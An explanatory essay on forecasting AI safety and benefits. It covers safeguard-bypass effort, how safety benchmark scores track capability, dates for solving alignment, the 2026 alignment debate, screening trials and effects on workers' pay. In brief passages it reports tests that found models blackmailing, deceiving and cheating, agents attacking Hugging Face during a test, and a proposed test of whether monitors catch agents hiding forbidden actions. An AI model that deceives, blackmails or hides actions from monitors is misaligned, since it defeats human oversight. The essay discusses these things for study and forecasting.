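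The human effort needed to get past a model's safeguards may be a steadier measure. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, compared two models released six months apart. Its experts took about 10 minutes to find a general way past the first model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for the second. Forecasters could extend such a series as they do METR's time horizon, which also uses hours of skilled work. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and the experts eventually got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

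Independence matters because a more capable model may score better on a safety test even if nobody has worked on its safety. Suppose that, across all the chatbots on sale, the percentage of distressed messages that a chatbot handles well depends on its capability score c roughly as follows:

expected safety = 60 + 0.4c.

The old algebra chatbot has a capability score of 50 and handles 80% of the messages well, as expected for that score. The new one has a capability score of 80 and handles 94% well, a gain of 14 points. Greater capability alone would have added 12 points, so only the other 2 might come from work on safety. Distressed pupils benefit from the whole gain, but those 2 points matter most to someone deciding whether to fund more safety research.

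### Safetywashing

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely scores on existing safety benchmarks follow capability. The title refers to presenting capability improvements as safety improvements.

Ren and colleagues started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks. They used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted combination of those scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and the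 researchers called anything below 40% low.

| Benchmark | What earns a high safety score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving the kind of answers people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get past safeguards | −31% |
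| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user wants | −67% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −88% |

Around half of the benchmarks were closely tied to capability. One surprising example is the Brier score, which researchers also use to test calibration, meaning whether a model is right 80% of the time when it claims to be 80% sure. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with plain accuracy. If a model is right with probability a and always states a confidence of c, its average score is

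(a − c)² + a(1 − a).

Only the first term of the Brier score measures calibration. A model that is right 95% of the time but reports 85% confidence scores 0.01 + 0.0475 = 0.0575. A perfectly calibrated model that is right 60% of the time scores 0.24, which is much worse. The Brier score still compares forecasters fairly when they answer the same questions, but it can make a more knowledgeable model look better calibrated than it is. A measure based only on the first term had a 20% correlation with accuracy.

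Ren and colleagues recommend that researchers report how strongly new safety benchmarks correlate with capability, and design benchmarks for which this correlation is low. They acknowledge that a benchmark with a low correlation isn't necessarily good. A strongly negative correlation also means that a benchmark depends on capability. The biosecurity test, for example, is close to a capability test with the scoring reversed.

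When a safety measure correlates strongly with capability, in either direction, forecasters can get much of the safety forecast from a capability forecast. Resistance to attack is harder to forecast because it depends more on what developers choose to do. The one safety benchmark in Steinhardt's 2021 contest measured resistance to attack, and progress on it fell short of the forecast.

### What researchers have measured since

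Models have changed a great deal since 2024. Later studies have also found that safety benchmarks often rank models differently. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 48 of which were usable. They grouped the benchmarks by what they were supposed to measure and checked whether those in the same group ranked the models similarly. Capability benchmarks generally did. Benchmarks for bias, for refusing harmful requests or for detecting unsafe content often gave unrelated rankings, and some gave nearly opposite ones.

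The marking method explained more of the agreement between benchmarks than their subject did. For example, two tests marked by an AI judge tended to rank models similarly even when their subjects differed. The overall findings were similar for models from before and after October 2024. Desai and colleagues warn that weak agreement needn't mean the tests are bad, because safety may consist of several separate things. If so, "Will AI be safer in 2028?" has no single answer, and forecasters have to specify which test's results they are predicting.

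Benchmark names can also be misleading. BBQ, a test of bias, includes questions such as "Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong?" The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. BBQ is often the only measure of bias that companies report when they release a model, so a forecast of their published bias scores would largely be predicting how well models reason.

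AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions, raise similar problems. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four benchmarks for agents. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and decides which were unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" would score 0.69 out of 1 on R-Judge's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

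Another benchmark, AgentHarm, gives a better safety score to an agent that completes less of a harmful task. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, ranked first of 18 on this measure, but it recognised only 4% of R-Judge's harmless records as harmless, the worst result of all. An agent can score well on AgentHarm because it refuses harmful tasks or because it is too incompetent to complete them, and a safety forecast based on scores that reflect incompetence will fail when the next model is more capable.

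Studies with few models can also suggest trends that aren't there. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between AgentHarm scores and the ability to recognise harmless records across seven models, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18. About a quarter of random groups of seven from the same 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

Two other recent results also need caution, and neither supports a general rule for deriving safety from capability. *ELBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI in education, found a correlation of −0.35 between safety and general capability across nine models. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.82 to +0.41, so the true correlation could be negative or positive. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether agents tend to misuse dangerous abilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's quality and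 its safety. Some of the most capable models did badly on it and others did well.

### Dates for solving alignment

Some forecasters ask instead when researchers will solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. At a meeting on AI safety in London in 2022, participants wrote their expected dates for human-level AI on a whiteboard. Few had worked out a date for solving alignment, and those few arrived at 2037. This led to a proposal to forecast "safety timelines" and compare them with AI timelines.

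As an example, suppose that the date for solving alignment follows a bell curve centred on 2037 with a standard deviation of 10 years. Suppose human-level AI is centred on 2033 with a standard deviation of 6 years. If the dates are independent, the chance that alignment comes first is

Φ((2033 − 2037) / √(10² + 6²)) = Φ(−0.34) ≈ 37%,

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. The dates may not be independent, because better AI tools could speed up both kinds of research. With a correlation of 0.8, the chance falls to about 26%, since whatever brings alignment forward tends to bring human-level AI forward too.

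The calculation is simple, but a safety problem may not be solved on any particular date. Flying, for example, became safe gradually, as engineers and regulators reduced the rate of fatal accidents over decades. The proposal was to ask 15 experts how confident they were that a particular solution would work. That would give the date on which experts became confident, which might be before anyone had tried the solution on the systems that matter.

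Good questions about alignment could still help to settle arguments. In *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the questions most likely to change the minds of the worried group tended to concern alignment. The sceptics would have learned more from questions about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful abilities. Metaculus has several questions related to alignment:

| Question | Earlier forecast | Later forecast or result |
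|---|---|---|
| Will the control problem be solved before "weak" AGI exists? | 10% (April 2022) | 1% (by November 2025) |
| Will OpenAI announce by 30 June 2027 that it has solved the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence? | 1% (September 2025) | 1% (June 2026) |
| What share of alignment experts surveyed in 2029 will consider alignment techniques sufficient? | 30.6% (July 2025), 40.6% (September 2025) | 19.8% (June 2026) |
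| Will a leading AI lab have no internal safety team in 2026? | 64% (September 2025) | Yes |

The control problem is how to keep advanced AI under human control, whether by aligning its aims or restricting what it can do. In Metaculus' *Will the control problem be solved*, 212 forecasters give a median probability of 1%, and an average of 4.5%, that it will be solved before the first AGI. The figure was 10% when Metaculus' essay *AI safety and timelines* reported it in April 2022. Forecasters then expected the first AGI in 2037, but by 2025 they expected it in 2027, which left ten fewer years to solve the problem. The fall therefore doesn't show that people lost faith in safety research. The essay adds that a "no" covers both complete failure and a solution that comes after the first AGI but before superintelligence.

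The essay also discusses counting research papers as a measure. Metaculus' method gives a count of 560 AI safety papers for the year to January 2022. Forecasts of this count are easy to check, but it measures effort rather than progress and misses unpublished work and papers that use new terms.

OpenAI set up a team in July 2023 to solve superintelligence alignment within four years, then disbanded it in 2024. NMorrison (2023) wrote the Metaculus question *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges* when the team began. The 1% forecast on this question is the chance that OpenAI announces success. This is not the same as the chance that somebody solves alignment by 2027, because OpenAI could announce success before achieving it, or another company could succeed first.

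The figures in Metaculus' *What percentage of AI alignment experts surveyed in 2029* (2025) are forecasts of a share of experts, so 19.8% is not the chance that alignment will be adequate. Fewer than 40 people had made a forecast, which may be why the figure rose by ten points in about two months and then halved. The survey result will also depend on who the organisers count as an expert. If 40 of 100 experts are satisfied, and half of those 40 leave the field because they think the work is done, only 20 of the remaining 80, or 25%, will be satisfied, although nobody has changed their mind. "Sufficient" can also mean sufficient for the models of 2029 or for much more capable ones.

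The question about safety teams has resolved, and its 64% forecast earned a Brier score of 0.13, which is lower and therefore better than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. But having a safety team is an imperfect measure of a company's safety work, because a company can close the team and move its staff into product teams, or keep a team that everyone ignores.

Informal polls have even looser wording. A commenter on *Community polls on alignment controversies* (2026) said his answers could range from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" depending on how the organisers defined their terms. He advised making the questions precise enough for Metaculus. That would help, but precise questions could still measure the wrong thing.

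### The 2026 dispute over alignment

Researchers looking at the same models disagree about how far alignment has come. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety in December 2025 because he thought current methods would be enough. The next month, David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment made no further progress.

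Optimists point partly to how developers now build AI. Researchers once worried about teaching human values to systems that learned by trial and error in simulated worlds. Language models learn from human writing first, so Garriga-Alonso says they understand human values "fairly innately". He also argues that progress has been smooth enough for developers to fail many times and learn from it. Researchers can practise on "model organisms", models deliberately trained to misbehave. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Transformer that basic methods for supervising AI with other AI had worked better than he expected.

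But Greenblatt also expects much of this to break down once models are far beyond human ability. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, thinks researchers are still working "on easy mode". Tests designed to provoke bad behaviour have found blackmail, deception and cheating. The computer scientist Stuart Russell believes that safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation, because they would have to make their systems millions of times safer to match the risk people accept from nuclear reactors.

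These views conflict less than they seem to, because the optimists are mainly describing existing models and the others future ones. Their probabilities aren't directly comparable, because Greenblatt's estimate of a 7% existential risk from misalignment assumes international coordination and large investments in safety, while Dalrymple's 5–8% assumes no further progress on alignment.

All these statements came before July 2026, when AI agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. The attack counts against the view that a system that understands human values will therefore respect them. It also fits Garriga-Alonso's argument that people can survive failures and learn from them, at least with today's agents. A better test of the dispute would measure whether weaker AI systems can still catch a stronger one misbehaving as the gap in ability grows. The optimists should expect the catch rate to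 stay high, while Greenblatt should expect it to fall at some point.

### Forecasts of benefits

Forecasts of AI's benefits are often forecasts of its use. In LEAP's early rounds, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030. That would save 1.8% of all working time if AI saves a tenth of each assisted hour, and 6% if it saves a third. The panel's median forecast was that by 2040 AI would matter to society about as much as electricity or the car. Both brought enormous benefits, but cars also kill more than a million people a year, so a forecast of AI's importance doesn't tell us how beneficial it will be.

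Medicine has better measures, because doctors run randomised trials. In Sweden's MASAI trial, about 106,000 women had breast screening with either AI support or the usual reading by two radiologists. Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in The Lancet Digital Health (2025) that AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0, and reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. The benefit to the women is less clear than the saving in labour, because some tumours found by screening would never have harmed them.

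A better sign is the number of cancers that appear between screenings, which tend to be the dangerous ones that screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a fall of 12%, but the trial was too small to rule out no difference. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.00155 + 0.00176) / (0.00176 − 0.00155)² ≈ 590,000 women,

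eleven times as many as MASAI had. A forecaster could be right about this benefit and wait many years for anyone to confirm it.

Even a correct forecast of the total gain doesn't show who receives it. If AI makes one person £1,000 richer and nine people £50 poorer, the group gains £550 but most of its members lose. Field experiments have found very different distributions of gains. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied about 5,000 customer support workers and found that an AI assistant increased the number of problems they solved per hour by 15% on average. Less skilled workers gained the most, and the best workers gained little.

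In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small business owners in Kenya an AI adviser and detected no average effect. Owners who had been doing well improved their results by about 15%, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse. A correct forecast of the average effect would have missed both changes.

Higher output doesn't necessarily raise workers' pay. The employer may keep the gain, pass it on to customers through lower prices, or do the same work with fewer people. Forecasts of benefit therefore need to name a group and an outcome that matters to it, such as the total pay of support workers.

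### Three paired questions

Each pair below joins a capability to a safety or benefit outcome. The capability questions have a deadline of 31 December 2028.

| Subject | Capability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising agents | Will an AI agent complete at least half of 100 secret software tasks that each take a skilled engineer about 40 hours? | **Safety, by the same date:** Will an AI monitor at least a year older than the best agent tested catch 95% of its attempts to hide a forbidden action, with false alarms on at most 1% of honest runs? |
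| Breast screening | Will an AI working alone find at least as many cancers as two radiologists in 100,000 scans that its developer has never had, with no more false alarms? | **Benefit, by the end of 2032:** Will randomised trials with at least 1.2 million women in total find at least 10% fewer cancers between screenings with AI support than without it? |
| Customer service | Will an AI system resolve at least 80% of 1,000 recent requests from customers of five companies, without human help? | **Who benefits, in May 2029:** Will the total pay of American customer service representatives, after inflation, be at least 90% of its May 2025 level? |

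Britain's AI Security Institute, or a similar body chosen in advance, would settle the questions about agents. It would instruct the best agent tested to hide a forbidden action in 300 runs and to work honestly in another 1,000. For breast screening, three cancer specialists with no stake in the products would check the scan test and combine the trial results by a method published beforehand. An independent auditor would pick the customer requests at random and ask those customers a week later whether their problem was solved. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the number of customer service representatives and their average pay. Multiplying the two gives their total pay, which reflects job losses as well as changes in average pay.

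A forecasting question is void if nobody runs the test or trial it requires in time. Counting it as "no" would reward forecasters for predicting a lack of funding.

Forecasters would give three probabilities for each pair: that the capability arrives, that the outcome happens if the capability arrives, and that the outcome happens if it doesn't. Suppose someone gives 70%, 40% and 80% for customer service, where the outcome is that workers' pay holds up. Their overall chance that pay holds up is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 52%. If the AI passes its test and pay holds up, they get a Brier score of 0.09 for the capability and 0.36 for the outcome given the capability. Their capability forecast was roughly right, but they were too pessimistic about AI's effect on pay.
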